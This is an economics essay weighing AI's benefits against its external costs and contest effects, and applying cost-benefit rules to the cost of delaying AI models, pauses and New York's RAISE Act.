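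Scientific results can spread widely, because one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. Google DeepMind has published the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins, which any biologist can look up for free. A student in Nairobi can use them to study a local parasite that no drug company would pay to investigate.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Nobody can own a theorem, so every mathematician can build on this one without paying Anthropic. The proof also established the many results that earlier papers had proved only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true.

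The proof's practical value could be anything from almost nothing to a great deal. Number theory had few uses for centuries before it became the basis of much of the encryption that protects online payments. Anthropic kept some of the proof's benefit because it got a lot of publicity from it.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems. But they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it. If competition to solve problems leaves fewer people who understand mathematics, a free proof can harm people who are not customers as well as benefit them.

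### Adding up both sides

Nobody seems to have measured AI's effects on both customers and outsiders, as economists have for Uber. Muller's rough comparison comes closest. Using an estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use, he puts its share of the damage from data centres at $3.7 billion a year. That would equal 2.4% of the gain if AI raised American GDP by 0.5%, and about 12% if it raised GDP by only 0.1%.

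Muller assumes these GDP increases rather than measuring them. The 15% figure is probably out of date, given how quickly AI companies have been building. The comparison also leaves out every external effect except pollution from electricity.

The damage can also be compared with what American users gain from AI. Based on surveys of users, the Stanford estimate of that gain is $183 billion a year, and the blogger's is $25 billion. Even if AI caused half the damage Muller attributes to data centres, that would be about $12 billion a year, which is less than the lower estimate. Pollution at this level is a good reason to clean up data centres, but it is only weak evidence that AI does more harm than good.

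The third premise holds up fairly well for the harm that researchers have measured best, but the effects they can't measure could be far larger. A yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of a $30 trillion disaster would cost an average of $30 billion a year, which is more than the blogger thinks American users gain. Unmeasured benefits could also be large. A cure for a common cancer, for example, could be worth trillions of dollars to patients.

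## Gains made at other people's expense

Some purchases are worth the price to the buyer but add nothing to society's total benefit, because they only transfer something of value to the buyer from someone else. Economists call competition for such a transfer a contest, and the money or effort people spend on it can be a loss to society.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only applicants for a job that each values at $1,000 more than their next-best option. They are equally good, so each has a 50% chance. A month of AI help costs $20, and an applicant with it has a 60% chance against one without it. Ana buys it, because raising her chance by ten percentage points is worth $100 to her. That cuts Ben's chance to 40%, so he buys it too. Each then has a 50% chance again but has spent $20.

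The AI company records $40 of revenue. Ana would want $80 to give up her subscription while Ben kept his, and Ben would want the same, so a survey would find $160 of consumer surplus. In fact the two of them have lost $40. If each subscription costs $5 to supply, the company keeps $30 of that and society loses $10. (The students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did were in a similar position.)

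This leaves out the time Ana and Ben save on writing, which could easily be worth more than $10. It also leaves out the employer, who may now find it harder to tell which applicant is better.

### Job applications

Employers can learn something about an applicant from a letter written for a particular job, partly because writing it takes effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an action that takes effort can work as a signal. If the action is easier for able people than for others, more of them will take it, and employers can use it to identify them. With a chatbot, anyone can produce such a letter with almost no effort.

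*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what this did to hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job description, and they marked down letters copied from the applicant's earlier ones.

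Before ChatGPT came out, a cover letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chance of getting a job on a freelancing website as much as cutting their price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of $14.85, or 42% less. Employers had good reason to care less about the letters, because their quality no longer predicted the freelancer's rating. Before ChatGPT, better letters took longer to write, and the freelancers who sent them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Letters written by the website's own AI tool scored more than twice as high as the average letter had before ChatGPT, and among these AI-written letters, the ones that applicants had spent the most time on tended to score lowest.

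Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and loses by modelling the freelance market before ChatGPT and simulating it with cover letters that carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They relied more on price, which put more able freelancers at a disadvantage because they tended to have higher costs. Wages fell by 5% and the freelancers' surplus by 4%. Employers gained slightly, because the lower wages more than made up for the worse workers. The total surplus fell by only 1%, so most of the effect was on who got the work.

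These results are simulated and probably overstate what had happened by 2024, since letters had lost less than half of their value to applicants. They also leave out AI's other effects, such as changes in how fast a freelancer can write the code. An employer with a $150 job won't hold three rounds of interviews, but companies that hire permanent staff have other ways of finding out who is good.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's launch of its AI tool in April 2023. Only members on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use the tool, so the researchers could compare applicants with and without it. Access seems to have raised an applicant's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though that estimate is uncertain. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants'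 past work on the site. There was no sign of a change in total hiring or wages.

This roughly fits the example of Ana and Ben. The tool may have helped the people who had it, while the number of jobs stayed the same. But the data cover only eight months, and Cui and colleagues call the finding preliminary. They also point out that relying on past work favours established freelancers over newcomers.

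Whether AI makes applicants' letters less informative depends on who gets the most out of it, according to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about research by the economist Bo Cowgill. If able people also use AI better, their letters could stand out more than before. On Freelancer.com, applicants who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get an offer, which hints at this effect. But *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most. This got them no extra interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters don't care much about.

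Competitors can also use up the gains from a new technology just by keeping up with one another. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) shows how this can consume all of the gains in a model of the competition for junior academic research jobs. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half. Employers considered about 17 applications per job instead of 12, which took extra time.

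### Knowing something first

Information can also be worth a lot to one person and nothing to society as a whole. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed this with an example about corn.

Everyone in a village has 100 bushels of corn now. Next year each will harvest 200 bushels if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. The villagers can trade promises of next year's corn. A bushel delivered only if the weather is good costs 0.3 bushels today, while one delivered only if it is bad costs 0.5 because corn will be scarce then.

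One villager secretly learns that next year's weather will be good. For 40 bushels today, she sells a promise to deliver 80 bushels if the weather is bad, which only she knows is worthless. She then trades the 40 bushels for promises of 133 bushels if the weather is good. Next year she has 333 bushels instead of 200. The village's total harvest is the same either way, so the extra 133 bushels come from her neighbours.

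If the whole village had heard the forecast, nobody would have bought her worthless promises, and everyone would have ended up with 200 bushels. Hirshleifer asks how much the village should pay for such a forecast and answers "None at all!" Yet the villager would gladly have given 20 bushels for it. If she had spent them building a weather station, the village would have been 20 bushels poorer.

The result changes when people can act on what they learn. Suppose each villager can give up one bushel now to plant an extra field that yields 2.5 bushels, but has to choose between a crop that grows only in good weather and one that grows only in bad. At the prices above, everybody plants the bad-weather crop. A public forecast of good weather would make them all switch, and a village of 1,000 people would gain 2,500 bushels. If only one villager learned the forecast, she would still plant the crop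 she knows will fail, because she can sell the promise of its harvest at the higher price.

AI forecasts can benefit society or mostly move money from one person to another. A public hurricane forecast lets people board up their windows. If a trading firm gets the same forecast an hour early and uses it to bet on orange prices, most of its profit comes from whoever took the other side of the bet. The firm might well pay more for that head start than a weather service could afford. Trading does make prices more accurate, which helps farmers decide what to plant, but correcting prices an hour sooner will rarely change what anyone plants.

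Overconfidence makes the waste worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners will share the cost if each is sure of winning their bets. Two investment funds may likewise each pay for AI to beat the other, and at least one will fail.

Hirshleifer thought that inventors could profit in the same way. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and made little from it because others copied it. But he was the first to know that cotton was about to boom, and he could have bought land suited to growing it. His profit would have come from the people who sold him the land too cheaply. An innovator's gains can therefore include transfers from other people as well as a share of the value created, and Hirshleifer saw no reason why the two should be similar in size.

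### Taking a rival's customers

A company can make money by taking another's customers even when no one is keeping a secret. In the earlier example, a bakery worth $200,000 loses half its customers, and half its value, to an equally good one next door. If the new bakery cost $60,000 to build, its owner has gained $40,000 and the first owner has lost $100,000. The town eats the same bread as before, so society is $60,000 worse off.

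Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect. They show that it tends to draw too many companies into a market when their products are identical, each has to pay a set-up cost, and prices stay above the cost of making one more unit. This is true even if competition lowers prices and people buy more, as in their main example. There, if *n* is the best number of companies for society and *m* is the number that actually enter,

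(*m* + 1)² = (*n* + 1)³.

Seven companies enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. In the first case, more than twice the best number of companies enter, but society loses only about 8% of the most it could have gained from the product before subtracting set-up costs.

The result can reverse when products differ. If the second bakery is the only one in town that sells rye bread, its customers gain something that its owner can't fully charge for, and too few such bakeries may open. Mankiw and Whinston find that either effect can outweigh the other.

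Frontier labs have enormous set-up costs, since each has to train its own models, and many of their customers could switch to a rival. If a lab takes $1 billion of business from a competitor, its revenue rises by $1 billion, but the customers gain only to the extent that the new model is better or cheaper. This is weak evidence that there are too many labs, because their models differ and competition probably makes them improve faster, an effect the 1986 model leaves out.

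### Other contests

A simple way to tell whether a product helps its buyer at other people's expense is to ask whether it would be worth as much to the buyer if everyone else had it too. A chatbot that explains a rash or repairs a spreadsheet would be, as would a translation app or a tutor for someone who wants to speak Italian on holiday. A tutor for a student competing for one of ten places at a medical school would lose some of its value. The tutoring may make her a better doctor, but if it gets her in, another applicant misses out.

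Advertising also benefits society only some of the time. If two similar pizzerias each spend $500 a month on AI-written adverts and sell as many pizzas as before, neither gains from the spending. But an advert that tells people about a cheaper or better pizzeria is useful to them, and AI can help a small pizzeria afford one. Either kind of advert could bring an AI company the same $500 in revenue.

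In a lawsuit over $1 million, whatever one side wins, the other loses. If both sides buy AI to produce twice as many documents, they spend more fighting over the same $1 million. But if AI lets each side prepare the same case for $30,000 instead of $100,000, they save $140,000 between them, and the AI company may earn less than it would from the extra documents. Lawsuits can also enforce people's rights and deter wrongdoing. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer might use a chatbot to recover a deposit her landlord had no right to keep, and this might discourage other landlords from doing the same.

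Cybercrime usually causes a net loss, because the victim loses more than the thief gains. A gang that uses AI to break into a hospital might collect a ransom of $1 million and cause $10 million of disruption. The hospital then has good reason to buy AI for its defence. An AI company could sell to both sides, and its revenue would grow even if hospitals ended up no safer than before. But finding and fixing a flaw in widely used software does bring a lasting benefit, because attackers can no longer use that flaw against anyone who installs the update.

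### When AI replaces a worker

Suppose a business pays a translator $100 to translate a brochure, and an AI company offers to do it equally well for $90. If the business switches, it saves $10, the AI company records $90 of revenue, and the translator loses up to $100 of income, but none of these figures measures the gain to society.

Let *C* be what it costs to supply the AI's translation and *A* the value of whatever the translator does with her time instead, including any value she puts on having it free. The customer gains $10, the AI company gains $90 − *C*, and the translator loses $100 − *A*. Adding these up gives

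10 + (90 − *C*) − (100 − *A*) = *A* − *C*.

Society gets the same brochure either way. It gains the translator's time and gives up the resources that the AI uses.

| Value of the translator's time elsewhere | AI costs $90 to supply | AI costs $20 to supply |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$90 | −$20 |
| $60 | −$30 | $40 |
| $95 | $5 | $75 |

The AI company's revenue is $90 in every cell. The translator loses at least $5 in all of them, even where society gains $75.

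Economists are usually optimistic because they expect most workers replaced by AI to lose little income. If employers compete for translators, someone who loses an afternoon's work worth $100 could probably earn almost as much from the next customer. The loss is larger when AI takes over the whole occupation at once, because the next customer has bought the AI too. A 55-year-old translator who has to start again as a shop assistant may lose a larger share of her income for the rest of her career.

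Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain why a small saving can be worse for workers than a large one. Automation lowers the demand for people's work by taking over their tasks. It also cuts costs, so companies can sell more and hire people for the tasks that machines can't do. If the AI did the $100 translation for $20, the company would save $80 and might publish brochures in five more languages, with more work for designers and printers. If the AI charged $90, the translator would still lose the job, but the company would have only $10 to spend on other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that replaces workers but saves little. One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced people without working very well.

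The usual reply is that displaced workers go on to produce other things, often in jobs that didn't exist before. Much historical evidence supports this. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farms adopted horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, workers' share of farming's value added fell from 33% to 17%. Yet demand for labour in the whole economy rose, because industry was expanding and needed machinists, managers and clerks. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept the point and cite an estimate that about half of American job growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed.

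New tasks may not appear as fast as automation removes old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, automation lowered the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. Over those thirty years, the difference adds up to a fall of about 10% in demand for labour, not counting the demand added by higher productivity. They inferred these numbers from changes in workers' share of each industry's income that wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain, so anything else that lowered the share, such as weaker unions, would be counted as automation.

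Galdin and Silbert's data show little displacement in the first year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Employers posted about 1,400 of the coding jobs in their sample each month both before and after the release, and the average winning bid fell only from $113 to $108. AI has since become very good at small coding jobs, so 2026 could look quite different. Even a sharp fall in postings wouldn't be enough to calculate freelancers' losses, because it wouldn't show what they did next.

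### Electricity bills near data centres

When household electricity bills rise after a data centre opens, the increase can be a price change, a cross-subsidy or a real cost.

The data centre's demand raises the price of electricity from 10 cents to 11 cents. Each household pays $10 more a month, and the owners of existing power stations receive an extra $100,000 for the electricity they were already selling to the town. This is a transfer, but it hurts each household as much as losing $10 in any other way.

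Second, the utility builds a power line that only the data centre needs. The line costs $6 million a year, and the utility divides that cost among all its customers according to how much electricity they use. If the households use half the electricity, they pay $3 million a year, or $25 a month each. This is a cross-subsidy, because the households are paying part of the data centre's costs.

The line itself is the real cost. It uses up $6 million a year of steel, land and labour, whoever pays for it. The cross-subsidy matters for the total as well, because it can lead to projects that aren't worth building. If the data centre is worth $4 million a year to its owner after all its other costs, the owner will build it when its share of the line is $3 million, and society will lose $2 million a year. Faced with the full $6 million, the owner would have gone elsewhere. (Pollution from the power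 stations is a further real cost, and it isn't on the bill at all.)

Data centres can also lower other customers' bills. A grid has large fixed costs, and a data centre that pays more than the extra cost of serving it leaves less of those costs for everyone else to cover.

Data centres can raise household electricity bills by pushing up the price of electricity or by shifting some of their own costs onto other customers (a cross-subsidy), and it is hard to tell how much each adds to an actual bill. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that how much of the cost households will bear is "surprisingly difficult to answer". The Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed the House of Representatives in September 2026, would have state utilities consider making very large customers responsible for the costs they cause. That would deal with the cross-subsidy but do much less about higher electricity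 prices, since a data centre could pay for its own power line and still push up the price for everyone.

The transfers can also go from poorer people to richer ones. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the financial burden from data centres' energy use, according to a study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). Such a transfer does some harm even though the gains equal the losses in dollars, because $10 a month is a bigger sacrifice for a poor household than for a rich one.

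## Counting benefits when deciding how fast AI should advance

Slowing AI by a month or a year would lose only part of its benefits, even if they are as large as its strongest supporters believe, and might prevent some harm. The last premise of the argument from revenue, that slowing AI would forfeit its benefits, therefore overstates the loss. Governments face similar questions when they decide whether to build a railway or limit a pollutant, and some have written rules for answering them.

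### The official rules

American agencies that write regulations follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration replaced the original 2003 version in November 2023. In January 2025 the White House ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 version, which it did that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version is therefore in force, although Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still sees a case for updating it.

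The British equivalent is *The Green Book* (2026), which UK officials must use for significant public spending and should use for regulations.

Under both sets of rules, officials compare a proposal with a baseline, which is what they expect to happen without it. If a lab already tests its models for three weeks before release and a proposed law requires four, officials count only the extra week of delay and whatever safety that week brings.

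Officials count what people gain and lose, which for a product means changes in consumer and producer surplus. A fall in a lab's sales is not in itself a loss to society.

Transfers cancel out in the total, but British officials must still show who pays and who receives them. Effects on people who are neither buyers nor sellers also count, but the Green Book normally covers only UK residents, and Circular A-4 concentrates on US residents and has agencies report effects abroad separately. If a British rule delayed an AI model worldwide, a British appraisal would leave out most of the users who had to wait and most of the people the delay might protect.

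The Green Book also requires officials to correct for optimism, because projects usually cost more, take longer and achieve less than their planners expect. An official who used a lab's forecast of how much its next model will benefit medicine would first have to lower the estimate.

### Why data-centre spending is a cost

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre that never opens. If all the materials and labour come from the same country, that country's GDP rises by $1 billion in the year of construction, even though the steel and the builders' time were used up on a building that nobody uses.

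A data centre that does open can be well worth its cost, but the benefit is what people get from the computing. Construction is a cost to society, and the Green Book lists it as one, including the builders' wages. It also tells officials to leave out changes in GDP when they compare options, and to ignore the extra activity created when builders spend their wages, because almost any public project has that effect whether or not it is useful.

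The cost to society can be smaller than the amount spent, because builders who would otherwise have been unemployed give up less by working on the site. But most of the resources have other uses. Rinehart (2026) compares AI to a "capital-intensive utility" in an appendix on the economics of computing in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, because every answer uses chip time and power, unlike another copy of a word processor.

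Money that a company has already spent should not affect the decision. If a rule left a finished $10 billion data centre idle for a year, the loss would be the value of what it could have done in that year, since the $10 billion is spent either way. Adding the idle building's value to the benefits that users miss would count the same loss twice, because the building is valuable only for what it does for users.

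Lawmakers often hear about GDP and productivity instead of consumer surplus. In ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), prepared for a congressional roundtable, the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, calculated that raising annual productivity growth by one percentage point would make American GDP 22% larger by 2045 and cut annual deficits by $640 billion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute has testified to Congress twice, and both times he summarised many studies of AI's effects on workers and companies but gave no estimate of consumer surplus. Such estimates have so far been more common in newspapers and working papers than in testimony.

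Productivity is still relevant because it can measure gains at work that surveys of chatbot users miss. But Atkinson's 22% comes from assuming an extra percentage point of annual growth and compounding it for twenty years. Congress also can't learn the cost of a delay from that figure. If the faster growth started a year later, GDP in 2045 would be about 21% larger instead of 22%.

### What a year's delay costs

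The same thing happens with consumer surplus. Take the estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that American users gain $183 billion a year, and suppose for the moment that this benefit has not started yet, will never change and will last forever. If *B* is the yearly benefit and *r* is the discount rate, the total is worth

∫₀^∞ *B*e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *B*/*r*.

At a discount rate of 5%, that is $183 billion / 0.05, or $3.66 trillion. Someone who wanted to argue against a delay might be tempted to use this number. But if the benefit starts *D* years late, everything after that date still arrives, and the loss is only

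(*B*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*rD*)).

For a one-year delay, this comes to about $179 billion, or 5% of the total. That is roughly the first year's benefit, as common sense would suggest.

The loss is larger if the benefit grows. Suppose the benefit starts at $183 billion a year and grows by 3% annually, and that a delay leaves AI permanently one year behind where it would have been. The total discounted benefit is then $183 billion / (0.05 − 0.03), or $9.15 trillion, and a year's delay costs about $446 billion. If AI instead catches up as soon as the delay ends, the cost drops to $181 billion. Researchers who keep working during a delay could make up some of the lost time, so the cost depends on whether a policy stops research or only delays the release of the finished product.

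The choice of discount rate matters much more for some of these figures than for others:

| Discount rate | Total value of a constant benefit | Cost of a year's delay, constant benefit | Cost of a year's delay, benefit growing 3% and always a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (2023 US rules) | $9.2 trillion | $181 billion | No limit |
| 3% (US rules in force, lower rate) | $6.1 trillion | $180 billion | No limit |
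| 3.5% (UK rate for the first 30 years) | $5.2 trillion | $180 billion | $1.26 trillion |
| 5% | $3.7 trillion | $179 billion | $446 billion |
| 7% (US rules in force, higher rate) | $2.6 trillion | $177 billion | $309 billion |

Switching between the two versions of Circular A-4 can more than triple the total benefit if AI's benefit stays constant, but it hardly changes the loss from a delay. If the benefit grows permanently, that loss can take almost any value. The unlimited figures depend on two assumptions that few people would accept together if they were stated explicitly: that AI's benefits grow forever at least as fast as the discount rate, and that society never makes up the lost year.

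The cost of waiting has to be compared with its benefit. If AI might cause a disaster that would destroy $10 trillion of value, cutting the chance of that disaster by one percentage point is worth $100 billion on average. In the constant case, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance by more than about 1.8 percentage points, for example from 5% to 3%. With 3% growth and a permanent lag, it would have to cut the chance by about 4.5 points.

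The Green Book calls a figure like this a switching value, the value at which an assumption would reverse the recommendation. Nobody knows the chance of disaster, but a switching value is still useful because people who disagree about that chance can at least agree on what they would need to believe for a delay to be worthwhile.

A pause needs to reduce the danger, not just delay it. If the $10 trillion disaster has a 5% chance of happening and a pause only delays that risk by a year, the pause saves only about $24 billion, the value of bearing the same expected loss a year later. A year's pause could easily be worth its cost if researchers learned how to make models safer in that time, but probably not if everyone just waited.

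### The models already on sale

The $179 billion is much more than people would lose under most real proposals, because a rule that holds back the next model leaves them with the current ones. They would lose only the extra benefit the next model would have provided.

Suppose the next generation of models would raise the yearly benefit by $60 billion, from $183 billion to $243 billion. Delaying those models by a year would cost about $59 billion, which would be worthwhile if the delay cut the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by 0.6 percentage points.

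Companies may not be ready for the next generation of AI. In his 2026 testimony, Rinehart points out that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the change took about twenty more years to finish. The largest gains came after owners redesigned their factories. He also describes a study of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots saved users an average of 2.8% of their time and had no measurable effect on pay or employment.

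If companies are still learning to use last year's models, waiting a few months for the next one may do them very little harm. But a model that needs less supervision could be easier to adopt, so a delay might hold back companies that had been waiting for one they could trust. The Danish data also date from when chatbots were far less capable, and today's agents can do whole tasks that those chatbots could only help with.

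A delay could do the most damage in medicine. If a future model would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying the treatment by a year would mean 100,000 more deaths, so Andreessen is right that a delay of this kind would kill people. At $6 million per life, the figure that Muller and his co-authors used for an average worker, the loss would be $600 billion, far more than the $179 billion above.

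Delaying an AI model that would help discover a treatment would not kill everyone the treatment would ever have saved, because the treatment would still arrive. A year's delay to the model might also delay the treatment by less than a year. If the treatment spends eight years in clinical trials and the hospitals running them are the bottleneck, finding the molecule six months later might delay the treatment by six months or by hardly any time. A policy could also restrict the most dangerous abilities of general models while leaving specialised medical models alone.

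### Should AI advance gradually?

Economists have modeled how fast a society should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the danger and whether society can reverse course.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. In their model, the best policy is to start with few industries and add more at an increasing pace as confidence grows.

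Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. In their model, the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, so a more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie in the future, so society gives up relatively little by waiting to learn about the risks. Companies that don't pay for all the damage will adopt the technology too quickly.

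In their main model, people learn about the danger over time, however much they use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024) questioned this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms only by using AI, slowing adoption also delays the discovery. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can stop using a technology once it turns out to be harmful.

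A simple calculation shows why Gans has a point. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of finding a case, while a release to 50,000 people has a 99% chance. About five people would get bad advice before the company could fix the chatbot. Releasing a model is a sensible way to find small faults, but it would be very dangerous to rely on release to find out whether a model can help somebody start a pandemic. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution suits harms that society can't undo, while Gans's argument suits harms that it can, and a single AI model can cause both.

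### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) considers the most extreme case. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones asks how long society should continue, given that it can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, and it brings a 1% chance of losing life that is worth *v* times as much as the consumption. It is worth continuing as long as

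0.10 > 0.01 × *v*,

so society should stop when *v* reaches 10. Jones starts with *v* at about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because another dollar matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy the dollars they have matters more.

The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, *v* rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone with twice the income, society should stop after about four and a half years. By then consumption has risen by 57%, and the total risk of extinction is about 4%.

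Both assumptions are respectable, and people's everyday choices give little guidance on which one to use for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer. A person's second million dollars is worth less to her than her first, but another ten years of good health may be worth nearly as much as the ten before. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about the expected length of her life would accept up to a 50% chance of death from a treatment that would otherwise give her 80 more years.

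Nick Bostrom (2026) builds on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which makes the most careful case that delay costs lives. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. The disease is ageing. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a young adult, people would live for about 1,400 years on average, while people alive today have about 40 years left. With a probability *p* that superintelligence kills everyone, developing it raises their life expectancy if

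1,400 × (1 − *p*) > 40,

which is true for any *p* below 97%.

That is a comparison with never developing superintelligence. Bostrom is more cautious about when to develop it. He thinks waiting is worthwhile while safety research is progressing quickly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

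The harm from waiting is easy to estimate on his terms. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, waiting a year takes that chance away from the people who die in the meantime. Everyone else gains if the wait makes superintelligence safer. Ignoring discounting, the two effects balance if the year raises the chance of success from 80% to about 80.6%. So even someone who believes in 1,400-year lives should want to wait while the chance of success is rising by more than about 0.6 percentage points a year, and to stop waiting when it isn't.

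Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, since extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would not harm most of them. Doubts about whether superintelligence could stop ageing also weaken the reason to hurry. If it added ten years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable *p* would fall from 97% to 20%.

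McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying a safe superintelligence would leave humanity exposed for longer to other threats it could protect against, such as engineered diseases. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, a year's delay reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it otherwise.

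*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines a similar question about pausing all of science, assuming that new technology will eventually bring a more dangerous period. The date when that period begins matters little. If it begins in 15 years instead of next year, the yearly danger would have to be only about 17% higher to make a pause worthwhile. The size of the danger matters far more, and experts' estimates of it differ by much more than 17%.

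### New York's safety law

Most real proposals are much more modest than a pause. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required companies that train the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan, test each model before releasing it and report serious incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that narrowed it. The legislature's version is the better example because it could have stopped or delayed a release.

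One cost of the bill is paperwork. Rinehart (2025) estimated in his first testimony, in *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, that compliance would take a company between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year. He got these figures by asking language models to read the bill as a compliance officer would, so they are rough guesses, and they may leave out the cost of running the tests. At $200 an hour, the higher estimate is about $560,000 per company. If five companies had to comply, the total would be $2.8 million, and the law would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 0.3 percentage points.

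Rinehart's larger objection is that dozens of states could each pass a different law. Fifty laws like this one would cost the five companies $140 million a year if none of the work overlapped. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, but small companies would struggle if the laws applied to them too, and requiring the same test in a different format for each state would not make anyone safer. He wants Congress to override some state laws, which would remove this cost whether or not Congress then required testing itself.

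Delay could cost far more than paperwork. Suppose testing holds back a generation of models by 30 days, and that generation is worth an extra $60 billion a year to users. The delay would cost almost $5 billion, more than a thousand times as much as the paperwork. That is too much to pay to prevent a single $1 billion disaster, the smallest the law covers, but it would be worth paying to cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000.

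Whether testing achieves that depends on several probabilities. Say that one new generation in 50 is dangerous, that a dangerous one leads to a $10 trillion disaster one time in ten, and that tests prevent half of these disasters. Testing then cuts the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000 and saves $10 billion on average, twice what it costs. If a dangerous generation leads to disaster only one time in a hundred, testing saves $1 billion and costs five times that. These numbers are invented, and a real appraisal would need evidence on:

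- how much longer testing takes than the tests that labs would run anyway
- how much more users would pay for the new model than for the best one already on sale
- whether later models also slip by 30 days or catch up
- how often tests miss a dangerous ability, which researchers can check by hiding one in a model on purpose
- what companies do when a model fails
- whether a developer outside the law's reach would release a similar model at about the same time
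- how likely the worst outcomes are without testing, and how bad they would be.

Economists can study what people lose by waiting for an AI product by comparing places that got it at different times. Google's Bard chatbot, for example, arrived in the European Union about four months later than in the United States in 2023. Labs could also publish how long their tests take. If only one lab has to wait, its customers can use a rival's model in the meantime, so their loss could be a small fraction of $5 billion even if the lab loses a lot of revenue.

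The chance of a disaster that has never happened is the hardest to estimate, and past accidents are little help. The Green Book warns that ordinary ranges of uncertainty often miss rare and extreme losses. It also suggests valuing flexibility when a decision is hard to reverse. A lab can still release a model after a month's delay, but it can't recall one once people have downloaded the weights. That is a reason to demand more evidence of safety before releasing an open-weight model than before releasing one the company can switch off.
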